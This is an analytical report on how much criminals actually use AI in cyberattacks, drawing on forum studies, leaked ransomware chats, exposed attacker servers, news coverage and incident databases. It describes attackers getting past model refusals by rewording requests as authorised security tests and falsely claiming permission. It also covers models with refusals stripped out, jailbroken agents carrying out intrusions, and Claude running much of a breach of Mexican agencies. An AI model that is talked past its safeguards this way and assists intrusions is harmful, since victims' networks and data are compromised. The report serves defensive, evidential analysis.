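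Hughes and colleagues had too many threads to read, so they used software to group them by topic and read 3,203 closely. They drew 600 of these from random samples and had an open-weight language model choose the other 2,603 as relevant to AI coding. The model's selections were longer and more detailed than the random ones. But the researchers warn that the model's selections alone would have been "wholly misleading", because coding was only a small part of what members did with AI. The model also marked 106 threads as showing that AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, but the researchers did not use these labels because it got such labels wrong so often.

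In the data up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to find a new vulnerability or to make malware harder to detect. Members who could already program saved time on routine code, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies, while beginners did better with ready-made scripts than with AI. AI made more difference in schemes that were already automated and earned very little per attempt, though these still took a lot of manual work. Examples include filling websites with generated articles to collect advertising money, running social media bots and some romance scams.

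They later added data up to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January 2026, large numbers of forum members started using Claude for coding, much as ordinary programmers did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it, and members often announced finishing an AI-built project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. The number of matching threads grew to 175,290, which implies about four times as many new threads a month as before, although the collection may also have grown.

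Hughes and colleagues rely heavily on what they did not find. They argue that if AI gave hackers a large advantage, members would be selling guides and tools based on it, as they have with earlier techniques. The argument is reasonable because members did share such guides for AI-generated websites and e-books, where AI was useful. However, Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the people who benefit most may have the least reason to post about it.

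The amount of discussion is also a poor measure of adoption. Talk about WormGPT and similar tools declined, and Hughes and colleagues think this was because the tools disappointed people. Talk about writing articles with AI declined too, but they think this was because it worked and members had less to ask. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from reading the threads, and counting threads would not distinguish the two cases.

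### AI talk at six stages of fraud

Dread is a forum on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine Dread communities, from February 2018 to January 2026. To choose the communities, they started with the main fraud community, listed the 20 others its members mentioned most often, and removed general discussion boards, official marketplace channels and communities with fewer than 100 posts.

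They then sorted the nine communities into six stages of fraud, from getting the tools to laundering the money, and searched for 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "deepfake".

| Stage | What members discuss | Posts and comments | With an AI term | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and malware | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
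| Technique sharing | Fraud methods and refund scams | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity forgery | Fake documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Fraud against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Sundriyal and colleagues call the first three stages upstream and the last three downstream, and they conclude that AI talk is concentrated upstream. Only 0.30% of all posts and comments contained an AI term, and even in the hacking community about 99% did not, so their summary's claim that AI "saturates" the upstream communities is far too strong.

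The contrast between upstream and downstream also depends almost entirely on the hacking community. Upstream communities wrote 91% of everything in the data, so most of the talk about almost any topic would be upstream. Without the hacking community, AI terms appeared in 0.14% of upstream posts and comments and 0.11% of downstream ones, a very small difference. Hackers talked about AI much more than other fraudsters did, perhaps partly because they like to discuss software.

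AI terms appeared 1.4 times a month before the release of ChatGPT and 29.1 times a month afterwards. They first appeared in the bank fraud community in May 2024, 18 months after the release, and in the money laundering community in February 2025, 27 months after it. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that new techniques could be spotted upstream long before criminals use them downstream. They may be right, but these two communities are small, so a rare topic would take longer to come up there even if interest were the same everywhere.

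WormGPT, FraudGPT and three similar names account for 109 matches in total. A match could be a satisfied customer's comment, a joke or a link to a news story, so the count doesn't measure use. The search also missed some real use because its terms did not include "AI" by itself. For example, it would not have counted a fraudster who wrote that "AI" had drafted his emails unless he also named a product.

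Both studies draw on open forums, so they miss many of the attackers who matter most, including state hackers and members of invite-only groups and private chats. Even on Dread, 8.8% of the accounts wrote 48.4% of the content, so the data overrepresent the most active users. The Dread data end in January 2026 and the Cambridge data in July, before the attack on the British schools and the fully automated attack that Google reported.

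### Private chats and exposed servers

In May 2026, researchers were studying internal chats from The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, that someone had posted on an underground forum. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) analysed 3,366 messages and counted 66 confirmed victims. The threat intelligence company KELA described the group's use of AI as "practical and selective". The group used "abliterated" models, which are models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. A member called zeta88 told the others that he had "vibe-coded" some of his work.

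Gang members have less reason to advertise to each other than to strangers, though they may still show off. Check Point Research believes the leak of their messages is only partial, so whoever released them may have chosen which to include.

A more detailed record came from attackers who had left their own servers open. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026), published on 20 October, described the operations of affiliates of the INC and The Gentlemen ransomware groups. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the seven servers held AI chats, stolen passwords and 46 versions of encrypting software. The chats contained 8,257 messages from 133 sessions, an average of 62 per session.

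The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes how an operator wrote a prompt about a particular victim and gave it to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. OpenCode sent the prompt to commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. The agent then carried out the intrusion while the operator reviewed every step. If a model refused, the operator usually rewrote the request to sound like an authorised security test rather than switching to another model.

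SOCRadar estimated that the attackers had targeted 62 organisations. Once inside a network, they mapped it, tried to gain administrator rights, collected passwords and copied files from finance, legal and other sensitive departments. They also used AI to keep notes on their victims, stolen passwords and the progress of each campaign.

These records are useful because they show which attacks were carried out and which were only planned. They mention seven known vulnerabilities, but the attackers had exploited only three. The attackers had prepared to use a fourth, with no confirmed break-in, and had only developed or discussed attacks on the other three. An advertisement for the same operation could have listed all seven. The logs also show mixed results against companies' security software.

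Even private records can be exaggerated, though. The attackers' system was called an "Autonomous Red Team Kill Chain Framework", although a person approved each step. The operators also lied in the chats, telling the models they had permission. The models' output may have included made-up successes, as Claude's did in the GTG-1002 campaign.

The messages are strong evidence that ransomware affiliates use AI for real attacks, but weaker evidence of how much it helps them. SOCRadar, which sells threat intelligence, identified reused passwords as the attackers' main advantage. In one case, a single password opened the victim's remote access, servers, backups and security systems. An AI agent may have tried that password in more places and more quickly, but a person could also have done a lot of damage with it.

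The find also shows what the forum studies could miss. In their data up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of agents that automate the running of a criminal operation, and in 2026 they saw agents mostly doing routine administration. But ransomware affiliates were using agents to break into networks. Some of this may have started after the forum data ended, and people who attack companies for a living may also not discuss it on a public forum. The affiliates used an ordinary coding agent and commercial models, as Hughes and colleagues would have predicted, and did not need anything like WormGPT.

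### Who leaves a server open

Two more finds followed within six weeks. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reported on 27 November that in four weeks an attacker's jailbroken agent had taken over 1,093 servers running Metabase, a data analysis program. As with GTG-1002, it is unclear how much the agent did that ordinary scripts could not.

Three days later, the security company CloudSEK published its analysis of a server belonging to an affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware group. According to ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server*, the affiliate also used OpenCode, and kept handover files so that each new AI session could continue where the last one stopped. Every confirmed break-in began with a leaked password, a default password or software that the victim had not updated. This affiliate had attacked Metabase servers on a large scale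 too, so anyone counting incidents should check whether the two reports describe some of the same attacks.

All of these attackers made the basic mistake of leaving their servers exposed, so they may not be typical. Careless attackers might depend on AI more because they have fewer skills of their own. In that case, evidence from exposed servers would exaggerate how important AI is to most criminals. But Hughes and colleagues found that skilled people get the most out of AI, and they are probably also better at protecting their servers. Careful attackers could therefore be getting more help from AI than the exposed ones, perhaps from open-weight models.

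Using an agent may also make exposure more likely, because agents produce session logs and handover files that someone working by hand would never write. Suppose that one affiliate in five uses an agent, and that those who do are three times as likely to leave something revealing on an open server. Agents would then appear on

(0.2 × 3) ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 43%

of the servers that researchers find, more than double the true share. If security companies are also more likely to publish a find when it involves AI, the share in published reports will be higher still. SOCRadar and CloudSEK could help to correct this by reporting how many criminal servers they examined in the same period and how many had no trace of AI.

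## How news coverage and incident databases alter the record

Developers, vendors and criminals have some direct knowledge of the attacks they describe. Journalists mostly work from what these sources tell them, and the people who keep incident databases work from what journalists and companies publish. Either group can add AI to a story, or give it a larger role, without any new evidence.

### The French supermarket freezers

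On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers switched refrigerators and freezers in about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets to defrost. Some units reached 50°C, and shops had to throw out fresh and frozen food. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cited a French broadcaster's report that the attackers had targeted older software on controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (Leicester and Corder, 2026) reported that France's cybersecurity agency told shops to put the equipment behind a protected connection, update it and change the passwords, advice that also pointed to ordinary weaknesses.

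In an Associated Press story on 13 October, *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems*, Charlton and Durbin (2026) wrote that it was "unclear" whether the attack involved AI. Under a subheading about what "experts" thought of AI and cyberattacks, they quoted one expert, the computer engineer Varun Chandrasekaran. He said that advances in AI had contributed to a rise in incidents, and raised the possibility that an AI lab's experiment had caused this one. OpenAI had breached an Australian health department's website the month before, which made his suggestion more plausible, but nothing in the story connected a lab to the freezers. Christopher Whyte, a security scholar quoted earlier in the story, thought the attack was "not too difficult" and that someone had almost certainly left the controls open to the supermarkets' wider network.

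On 22 October, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, included the attack in a newsletter post titled *Breaking news: U.S. banks are taking hits from AI agents*. He wrote that the attack "may have been facilitated by agents" and linked to its Wikipedia article, which did not mention AI agents.

Lawson (2026) responded the next day in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*. Lawson, the communication scholar who in 2013 compared cyber-doom scenarios with real disasters, recognised several techniques from those older warnings in Marcus's post. One is conflation, which combines different threats into a single large one. Marcus had put AI agents in bank accounts, cyberattacks in Japan, a Latin American "cybercartel" and deepfakes on one list. Another is strategic ambiguity, or wording vague enough for readers to supply their own conclusion. The claim that agents "may have" helped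 is hard to disprove, but a reader who already fears AI agents will probably conclude that they did.

Lawson also accused both Marcus and the Associated Press of appropriation, which means using the fear caused by one event to warn about a different kind of event. In its extreme form, appropriation means attributing the event to a cause for which there is no evidence. The last technique is determinism, which means presenting a possible future as certain. Lawson's example was Chandrasekaran's remark that people should "absolutely expect" more such attacks because of AI.

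The criticism of the Associated Press is a little harsh, because its reporters did not know whether the attackers had used AI and told their readers so. But a journalist could say the same about almost any cyberattack in its first two days, when investigators seldom know much about the attackers' tools. If several paragraphs about AI follow that statement, readers may think there is a specific reason to suspect AI was used.

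Identifying a rhetorical technique does not prove that the claim is false. For evidence that it was, Lawson relied on a report by the news site Politico, whose experts thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods against devices needlessly exposed to the internet. Politico also noted that most attackers increasingly use AI to work faster, so its experts had not ruled out that these hackers used AI.

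A second wave of attacks hit at least 115 supermarkets in seven other countries on 2 November. The next day, Euronews published *Why are supermarket freezers being hacked across Europe?* (2026), with a full headline ending in "and could AI make it worse?" In the summary that search engines and social media display, this became "why will it get worse with AI?" The German version's web address contains the German words for "experts warn of AI threat".

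The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a more ordinary explanation, describing the French fridges as "connected directly to the internet with default passwords" in an Associated Press story that also ran as ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace said that nobody had needed a zero-day to get in. *'Of extreme gravity'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Danfoss had published a warning about one serious flaw in its controllers in March 2025, 19 months before the French attack.

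On 9 November, the French government blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps that investigators had previously linked to attacks on American water utilities (Martin (2026), in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). If that is right, the attack was not an AI lab's experiment, but the Iranian hackers may still have used a model. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists a confirmed case from 2024 in which CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group also known for attacking water utilities, used ChatGPT to research industrial controllers. However, a model would have helped little against a controller that was open to the internet and still had its default password.

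### A gang too busy to collect

On 1 December 2026, Reuters published a story about security companies that got more calls from victims in October than they could handle. Claims Journal reprinted it as *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). The story ends with an anecdote from Guy Segal, the chief executive of Sygnia, an Israeli incident response firm. When an American company tried to pay a ransomware gang, the gang replied "We are too busy currently", asked the company to wait patiently, and promised to return when it had capacity.

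The message as quoted does not mention AI or explain why the gang was busy. Segal took it as a sign that criminals were also struggling to keep up with the number of hacks. The rest of the story, which drew on a Reuters survey of 16 firms, attributed the rise in attacks to AI tools. A reader could easily link the gang's workload to AI, although neither Segal nor the gang is quoted as doing so.

TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, published the same day, made the connection explicit. Its headline claimed that hackers were carrying out so many "AI-based attacks" that they had no time to collect ransoms. This generalized from one gang to hackers as a whole and presented AI as the reason for the delay.

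Even the original anecdote may be second-hand. Segal told Reuters that an American company facing a ransom demand had called Sygnia on 29 October, and that Sygnia turned away everyone who called that day. This appears to be the company in the anecdote. If so, Sygnia was not handling the case when the company called, and Segal may have learned of the message from somebody else. The story names neither the gang nor the victim, so other investigators can't easily check the wording or ask what the gang was busy with.

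The gang may have lost its negotiator, had technical trouble or been hiding from the police. TechRadar's interpretation is also possible. If AI speeds up break-ins while people still negotiate and handle the payments, a backlog of victims will form at those later stages. But a gang that had recruited more affiliates would have the same backlog. So the message is weak evidence that this gang was unusually busy, and almost no evidence that AI was the reason.

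### From articles to entries

Incident databases turn such stories into numbers, and they differ mainly in who decides what counts as an incident. Anyone can submit a news article or other report to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether to accept it and whether it describes a new incident. The database covers alleged harms and near misses from every kind of AI system, including self-driving cars, so cybercrime is only part of it. The editors can recognise that five articles describe one fraud, but they review only what someone has noticed and submitted.

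The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find relevant news articles and group those that seem to describe the same event. It separates incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. Software can cover far more news than volunteers can, but it classifies events by what the articles describe, and an article about an attack can discuss AI for many reasons. For example, the ABC News page about the freezers lists "Artificial intelligence" as a keyword, but when the quoted officials and experts explained how the attackers got in, they blamed old equipment and weak passwords.

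Even a fairly accurate classifier can produce a list that is mostly wrong when true cases are rare. Suppose 100,000 articles include 500 about real AI incidents. If the software finds 90% of those and wrongly accepts 1% of the others, it will return 450 correct articles and 995 wrong ones. The OECD's software may do much better, but grouping the articles into events would not remove the wrong ones.

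*AI Hacking Incidents*, the database that lists the CyberAv3ngers case, covers only cyberattacks. Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, built it because he wanted to know how much attackers really use AI, as Miessler (2026) explained in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*. Each operation gets one entry. To qualify, it must appear in a published account by an AI developer, security company, government or news outlet, and AI use must be "stated or credibly suspected". On 17 November 2026 the database had 289 entries, with one of three evidence grades for each:

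- **Confirmed (146 entries):** the model provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence such as telemetry, recovered prompts or malware that calls a language model.
- **Strong (110):** a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces, such as code that looks as if a model wrote it.
- **Suspected (33):** AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand, from a single secondary source or based on the attacker's own claim.

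The grades concern only whether the attackers used AI, so even a confirmed entry may involve no uplift. An entry can also be graded "confirmed" without an outsider checking the evidence. A campaign like GTG-1002 would qualify on Anthropic's word. At the other end of the scale, an editor who found Chandrasekaran's comment credible could have entered the French freezer attack as "suspected" in October.

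The database also records how much of each attack AI carried out. The last column below covers the cases in which AI ran on its own or was semi-autonomous.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

These counts appear to show a steep rise in AI-enabled attacks, but according to Miessler's site, they reflect what people noticed and wrote up, which is not the same as what happened.

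### How the counts go wrong

The number of incidents in a database depends on its rule for what counts as one, as the freezer attacks show. Canelakes describes the October attack in France, the November wave in seven other countries, an attack that same night on French blood storage through a different company's software, and suspicious refrigeration failures at American military shops in August. No one has publicly linked all four. A database could count them as one Iranian campaign, as four incidents, or as more than 800 if it counts each shop separately. Two editors could reasonably choose different rules, and their totals should not be compared.

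Miessler's count for 2024 has a similar problem. Five of that year's 27 entries are state hacking groups that used ChatGPT, all dated February, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced them together. Another three come from a report that OpenAI published in October. These two OpenAI publications account for eight entries, or 30% of the year's total. Treating each group as a separate operation is reasonable, but the groups had been using ChatGPT before OpenAI reported them, so the two jumps in the monthly chart partly reflect OpenAI's publication dates.

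Tracing each article to its origin makes ordinary duplicates easier to remove. The Associated Press wrote the freezer story that ABC News carried, and Claims Journal's article about the overloaded security firms is a Reuters story. A search for either story will find many outlets, nearly all of which depend on the same few reporters. Duplicates are harder to catch when two companies investigate the same attackers separately and give them different names.

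Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers, while 201 have one. An entry with one publisher can still be reliable, because sometimes only one organisation can see the evidence. Another publisher can't confirm what an attacker typed into Claude, for example, unless the attacker leaves a copy on a server. But if the single publisher is wrong, there is no other account to check it against.

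The remaining 31 entries are known only through another incident database, which creates a risk of circular citation. Suppose one database lists a case from a news story and a second copies the entry. A journalist then finds the case in both databases and writes an article treating it as well established, and both databases add the article as a source. The case now seems to have four sources, but all four trace back to the first news story. Marcus's post could have started such a loop if a Wikipedia editor had cited it as evidence that agents were involved in the French attack. Copied entries also make comparisons between databases less reliable, because two lists will overlap more than they would if each had found its cases independently.

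Adding cases long after they happened also distorts the trend. Miessler built the site over a few weeks in autumn 2026 and looked back almost four years. Recent attacks were still in the news, but an obscure report from 2023 may have disappeared from the web or never mentioned that a chatbot wrote the phishing email. The five entries for 2023 all involve cloned voices or faked faces, which suggests that striking cases from that year were easier to find than dull ones. The true number for 2023 was probably higher, so the growth since then looks steeper than it was.

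By contrast, the list undercounts attacks from the latest months because some haven't been reported yet. Bitdefender published its account of the attack on the British schools 45 days after the encryption, so an attack from early November might not have reached the list by the 17th. The total was already changing when the site launched. Miessler's announcement on 18 November gave 286 incidents, three fewer than the site's figure, and all three missing cases were from 2026. To compare years fairly, a database would have to record when each attack happened, when someone first published it and when an editor added it. Researchers could then count only the cases that became public within, say, three months of the attack.

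Novelty affects what gets published. In early 2024, it was news that state hackers had asked ChatGPT for help with research and code. By late 2026, hardly anyone would write an article about a criminal who did the same, but an agent that breaks into a network by itself is still widely reported. The share of entries in which AI did attack work rose from zero in 2024 to 45% in 2026. Part of this rise could come from companies and journalists losing interest in simpler uses of AI. If so, the databases increasingly underestimate how many attackers use AI and overstate how much it typically does for them.

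### What the databases are good for

Interest in novelty also makes some of the numbers more informative. If a company had found an AI system running a cyberattack in 2024, it would have had good reason to announce it, and journalists would have been keen to cover it. Miessler's list has no such case for 2024 and 79 for 2026. Poor detection could explain some of that difference, since detection has probably improved, but it seems unlikely that dozens of similar attacks took place in 2024 and none came to light. The list is therefore fairly good evidence that attackers have begun to use AI in a new way, though it can't show how common this has become.

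A public list is also easier to correct than a survey percentage such as Semperis' 84%. With Miessler's list, a sceptic can discard every entry graded below "confirmed" and still have 146 cases, or check a single entry's sources and argue that it deserves a lower grade. Miessler invites such corrections and writes that he has certainly missed some cases and got others wrong. Without a shared list, people would mostly argue from the few cases they remember, which tend to be the most dramatic.

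The incident databases would be more useful if they also kept rejected cases. An entry for the French freezers could record who first suggested AI, what investigators found and whether anyone produced evidence that a model was involved. With a few hundred such entries, researchers could estimate how often an early suspicion of AI turns out to be right.

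## Judging whether AI was used in a single attack, and whether it mattered

Someone who claims that AI was behind an attack has to answer three questions:

- Did the attacker use AI at all?
- Which steps did the AI carry out?
- Would the attack have failed, or been smaller, without it?

Each question needs different evidence. A chat log can prove that a gang used a model without showing that the gang needed it.

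### Traces of AI

A saved conversation between an attacker and a model is the best evidence that the attacker used AI, and it shows what they asked for. Investigators sometimes find these conversations on the attacker's server, and AI developers have them for accounts on their services.

Malware that calls a model while it runs is nearly as clear a case of AI use. Google's May 2026 threat report describes PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model and gets back instructions on where to tap. Analysts can read the prompt inside the program, so they know that it uses AI and what for. But finding such a program doesn't prove that anyone has used it in an attack, as the PromptLock prototype showed.

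Without the attacker's prompts or chats, investigators have to rely on behaviour. High speed is a sign of automation, but not necessarily of AI. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an attack on the AI company Perplexity that sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, which an ordinary script could do. The better evidence of AI was that the attacker changed its approach when something failed, for example by switching to a web browser when a simpler download tool stopped working. Investigators also found an exposed server that held the campaign's working files, and traced the operation to an open-source AI agent called CAIRN.

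Repeated failure is also ambiguous evidence of AI use. In an April 2026 intrusion, part of a campaign against Mexican organisations, Unit 42 watched an attacker struggle to copy sensitive files with a series of numbered scripts. Unit 42 considered this trial and error consistent with a language model, but an unskilled person might also fail repeatedly and number each attempt. The attacker's server provided a stronger clue, because it hosted a program for chatting with several models.

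### How much a clue is worth

A clue is useful if it turns up more often in attacks with AI than in attacks without it. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often:

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the attacker used AI ÷ chance of the same evidence if not

Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

For example, a security company might report AI in 80% of the attacks that involved it and, by mistake, in 20% of those that didn't. Its report has a likelihood ratio of 4. A reader who started at even odds (1 to 1, or 50%) should move to 4 to 1, which is 80%. If another company with the same record investigates separately and agrees, the odds become

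1 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1

or 94%. But if the other company merely repeats the original report, it would have published the same thing whether or not that report was right. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

Many cases fall in between. Analysts who re-examine files that another company found can catch a misreading but may not notice a forged file, so their agreement should get a ratio between 1 and 4.

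The starting odds also matter. A reader who began at 1 to 20, because AI was rare in that kind of attack, would reach only 16 to 20, or a 44% probability, after two independent reports.

Likelihood ratios can also change over time. Suppose 60% of the scripts from attackers who use AI contain long, tutorial-like comments, and a few years ago only 3% of other attackers' scripts did. The ratio was then 20, so finding such comments would have moved a reader from even odds to a 95% probability that the attacker used AI. But attackers copy code from public projects, and programmers now write much of that code with AI. If such comments now appear in 30% of the scripts from attackers who never use AI themselves, the ratio drops to 2 and the probability to 67%. The ratio drops further if attackers who do use AI delete the comments.

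The starting odds that an attack involved AI rise as more attackers adopt it. An analyst who labels every heavily commented script as AI-written may therefore be right more often over time, even as the comments become weaker evidence.

### The school attack

Bitdefender had no chat logs from the 3AM ransomware attack on the British schools, so it based its case for AI use on the attacker's behaviour, especially the quick, evenly spaced retries. New tasks took longer, with commands two to sixteen minutes apart before one series of retries. That is about the pace of someone reading the output and deciding what to do. Baciu thinks a person was probably choosing the tasks while a model handled the retries.

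The even timing could also occur without AI, because an affiliate with a file of prepared commands could paste in a completely different one as quickly as a slightly altered one. But people usually prepare commands that have worked before, and the faulty call to the backup software is unlikely to have been one of those. A careless person could make that mistake too, but would probably need extra time to write a new command from scratch. The two clues together are therefore more convincing than either alone.

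Bitdefender could measure how unusual the timing is. It analysed about 700,000 security incidents for an earlier study, and records of intrusions from before 2022 would show how often people retried at such an even pace without chatbots.

It is less clear which steps the AI carried out, because a person may have been pasting its commands in by hand. Baciu suspected that a model had helped link the schools' separate domains, since this is repetitive work in which each error shows what to fix next, but called that "interpretation and not a finding". *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack* (Ofonagoro, 2026) called the attack AI-assisted, but Baciu uses that term for cases where AI only helped build the tools, and here a model seems to have been working inside the network.

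If AI mattered anywhere, it was probably in linking the domains, because this took the intruder from one network into others. Without AI, an affiliate who couldn't do this alone would have caused less damage. But apart from the encrypting program, the attacker used Windows' own tools and a few public ones, as ordinary ransomware gangs do, so there is little reason to think the attacker couldn't have done the work alone. The time saved was probably unimportant too. If a person had needed ten minutes for each of the nine retries instead of about one, that would have added less than an hour and a half to an intrusion that lasted nine days.

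### Google's zero-day

In May 2026, Google announced that criminals had planned to use a zero-day exploit developed with AI in a mass attack. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used a model to discover the flaw and to turn it into a working exploit, though it did not think the model was Gemini.

Much of the evidence was in the code. The script had textbook formatting, detailed help menus and many explanatory notes, but these become weaker clues as ordinary programmers adopt AI. A much better clue is the script's invented score on CVSS, the standard scale of vulnerability severity. Few criminals would bother to rate a secret exploit for their own use, but a model might well add a score because public descriptions of vulnerabilities usually have one.

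These features show that a model probably wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google inferred that AI had also found the flaw from the type of flaw it was. The tool's developer had written in an exception that contradicted the login rules, so the code ran normally but its logic was wrong. Google argued that automated scanners tend to miss such flaws, while language models are good at finding them. A scanner is therefore unlikely to have found it, but people who read code carefully also find logic errors. The likelihood ratio has to include that possibility, so the evidence that AI found the flaw is weaker than the evidence that it wrote the script.

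Later accounts added no new evidence, though some were more confident. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) kept the uncertainty in its headline. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) called it the "first confirmed case". In the OECD's incident monitor, the machine-written entry *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* treats the same coding features as confirmation and claims that the criminals tried to use AI to find the flaw "autonomously", whereas Google had written only that AI supported the discovery. A reader who has seen Google's report should give all three accounts a likelihood ratio of 1.

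The exploit does not seem to have made much difference. It worked only for someone who already had a valid password. Google thinks it may have prevented the attack by discovering the plan, and SiliconANGLE reports that the criminals' errors probably hindered it. Criminals were using zero-days in mass attacks before this case, and Google described these criminals as prominent, so they may have been able to find or buy another one. It would help to know whether they had used zero-days before they had AI.

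### The Mexican breach and the denials

In late February 2026, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government agencies and steal 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records must include companies, dead people or duplicates. Gambit also had a reason to want attention. It announced $61 million in funding the same day, according to a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal (2026) reprinted.

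The evidence that the hacker used AI is very strong. Gambit found long conversations with Claude that the attacker had left exposed online. Anthropic investigated, confirmed the misuse and banned the accounts. Anthropic has its own records, so its confirmation is much more independent than a second reading of Gambit's files would be.

The logs are also fairly good evidence of what the AI did. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, which summarises Gambit's technical report, Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity. The attacker entered more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands. At roughly five commands per prompt, a person was directing the AI closely. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* supports this, describing an operator who interrupted and corrected the agent whenever it went off course.

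ChatGPT's role is less clear. Gambit reported that the attacker used an OpenAI model to turn data from 305 servers into 2,597 reports, while OpenAI said its tools had refused to comply when the hacker tried to break its rules. Both could be true if OpenAI was referring only to openly malicious requests, because a request to summarise a document can look harmless.

It is also unclear whether every named agency was breached. The national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco said only federal networks were affected. SC Media reported that the tax authority also dismissed the claim. Valverde (2026) reported in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* that a Mexican ministry was investigating whether outsiders had broken in or insiders had misused their passwords.

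Likelihood ratios also help in weighing denials. Suppose 70% of breached agencies would deny having been breached, because they hadn't noticed or were embarrassed, and 95% of agencies that had not been breached would deny it too. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 70 ÷ 95, or about 0.74, and would lower odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a breach only to about 3 to 1. A denial would deserve more weight if the agency published the results of a forensic search or showed that the supposedly stolen files did not match its records.

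Several companies supported Gambit's account, but they did not all have separate evidence:

| Company | What it examined | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dragos | More than 350 files, with Gambit | A specialist check on the attack on a water utility |
| Oasis Security | Chats and stolen files from an attacker's server | Another reading of the attacker's own records |
| Trend Micro | An exposed server it identified in its own investigation | Six agencies breached in the first nine days |
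| Unit 42 | A later intrusion, seen from a victim's computer | Evidence from outside the attacker's records |

Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) and Unit 42's report list the same server address, an indicator of compromise that links the later intrusion to the original campaign. Unit 42's evidence shows that the group could break into Mexican organisations, but it does not establish that the group got into the electoral institute.

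The number of victims reported also varies. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports ten agencies and a financial institution, while Live Science reports nine agencies. Breaches of several Mexican agencies seem very likely, but the full list is less certain. The OECD monitor's entry, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data*, mentions the denials but accepts the breach based on "the report and expert analysis". It doesn't consider how much of that analysis used the same files.

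It is harder to tell whether Mexico would have kept its data if the attacker had not used AI. In late January 2026, the group Chronus leaked 2.3 terabytes of data from Mexican institutions, including the tax authority. That is about fifteen times as much as Gambit reported. TV Azteca (2026) blamed weak security and low investment. Nobody has shown that Chronus did this without AI, and the amount of data stolen is a crude measure of harm, but these agencies' data was clearly not hard to steal.

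In the attack on Monterrey's water utility, AI led the attacker to try a more dangerous target but didn't make the attack more successful. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial systems. Claude identified a server connected to the utility's control equipment as important and tried to guess the password. It failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls.

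### Could an ordinary script have done it?

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry attack in 2017, thinks people often credit AI with automation that attackers already had. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026), he points to SQL Slammer, a self-spreading program from 2003 that doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds. Criminals can also rent malware, phishing services and access to company networks, and Hutchins thinks these are cheaper and better than what most criminals could build with AI.

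People still do most of the work between the first break-in and control of the whole network. Hutchins argues that this work rarely requires AI, because the steps are similar in most networks and a simple script could carry them out. He thinks gangs haven't written that script because their attacks already succeed often enough. He notes that the average time intruders took to move beyond the first machine was falling before ChatGPT came out, and reached 29 minutes in 2025. But the CrowdStrike chart he uses begins in 2021, so it covers less than two years before ChatGPT's release.

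Hutchins also cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending it. He calculates that each success cost between $8,000 and $42,000, enough to hire several human hackers.

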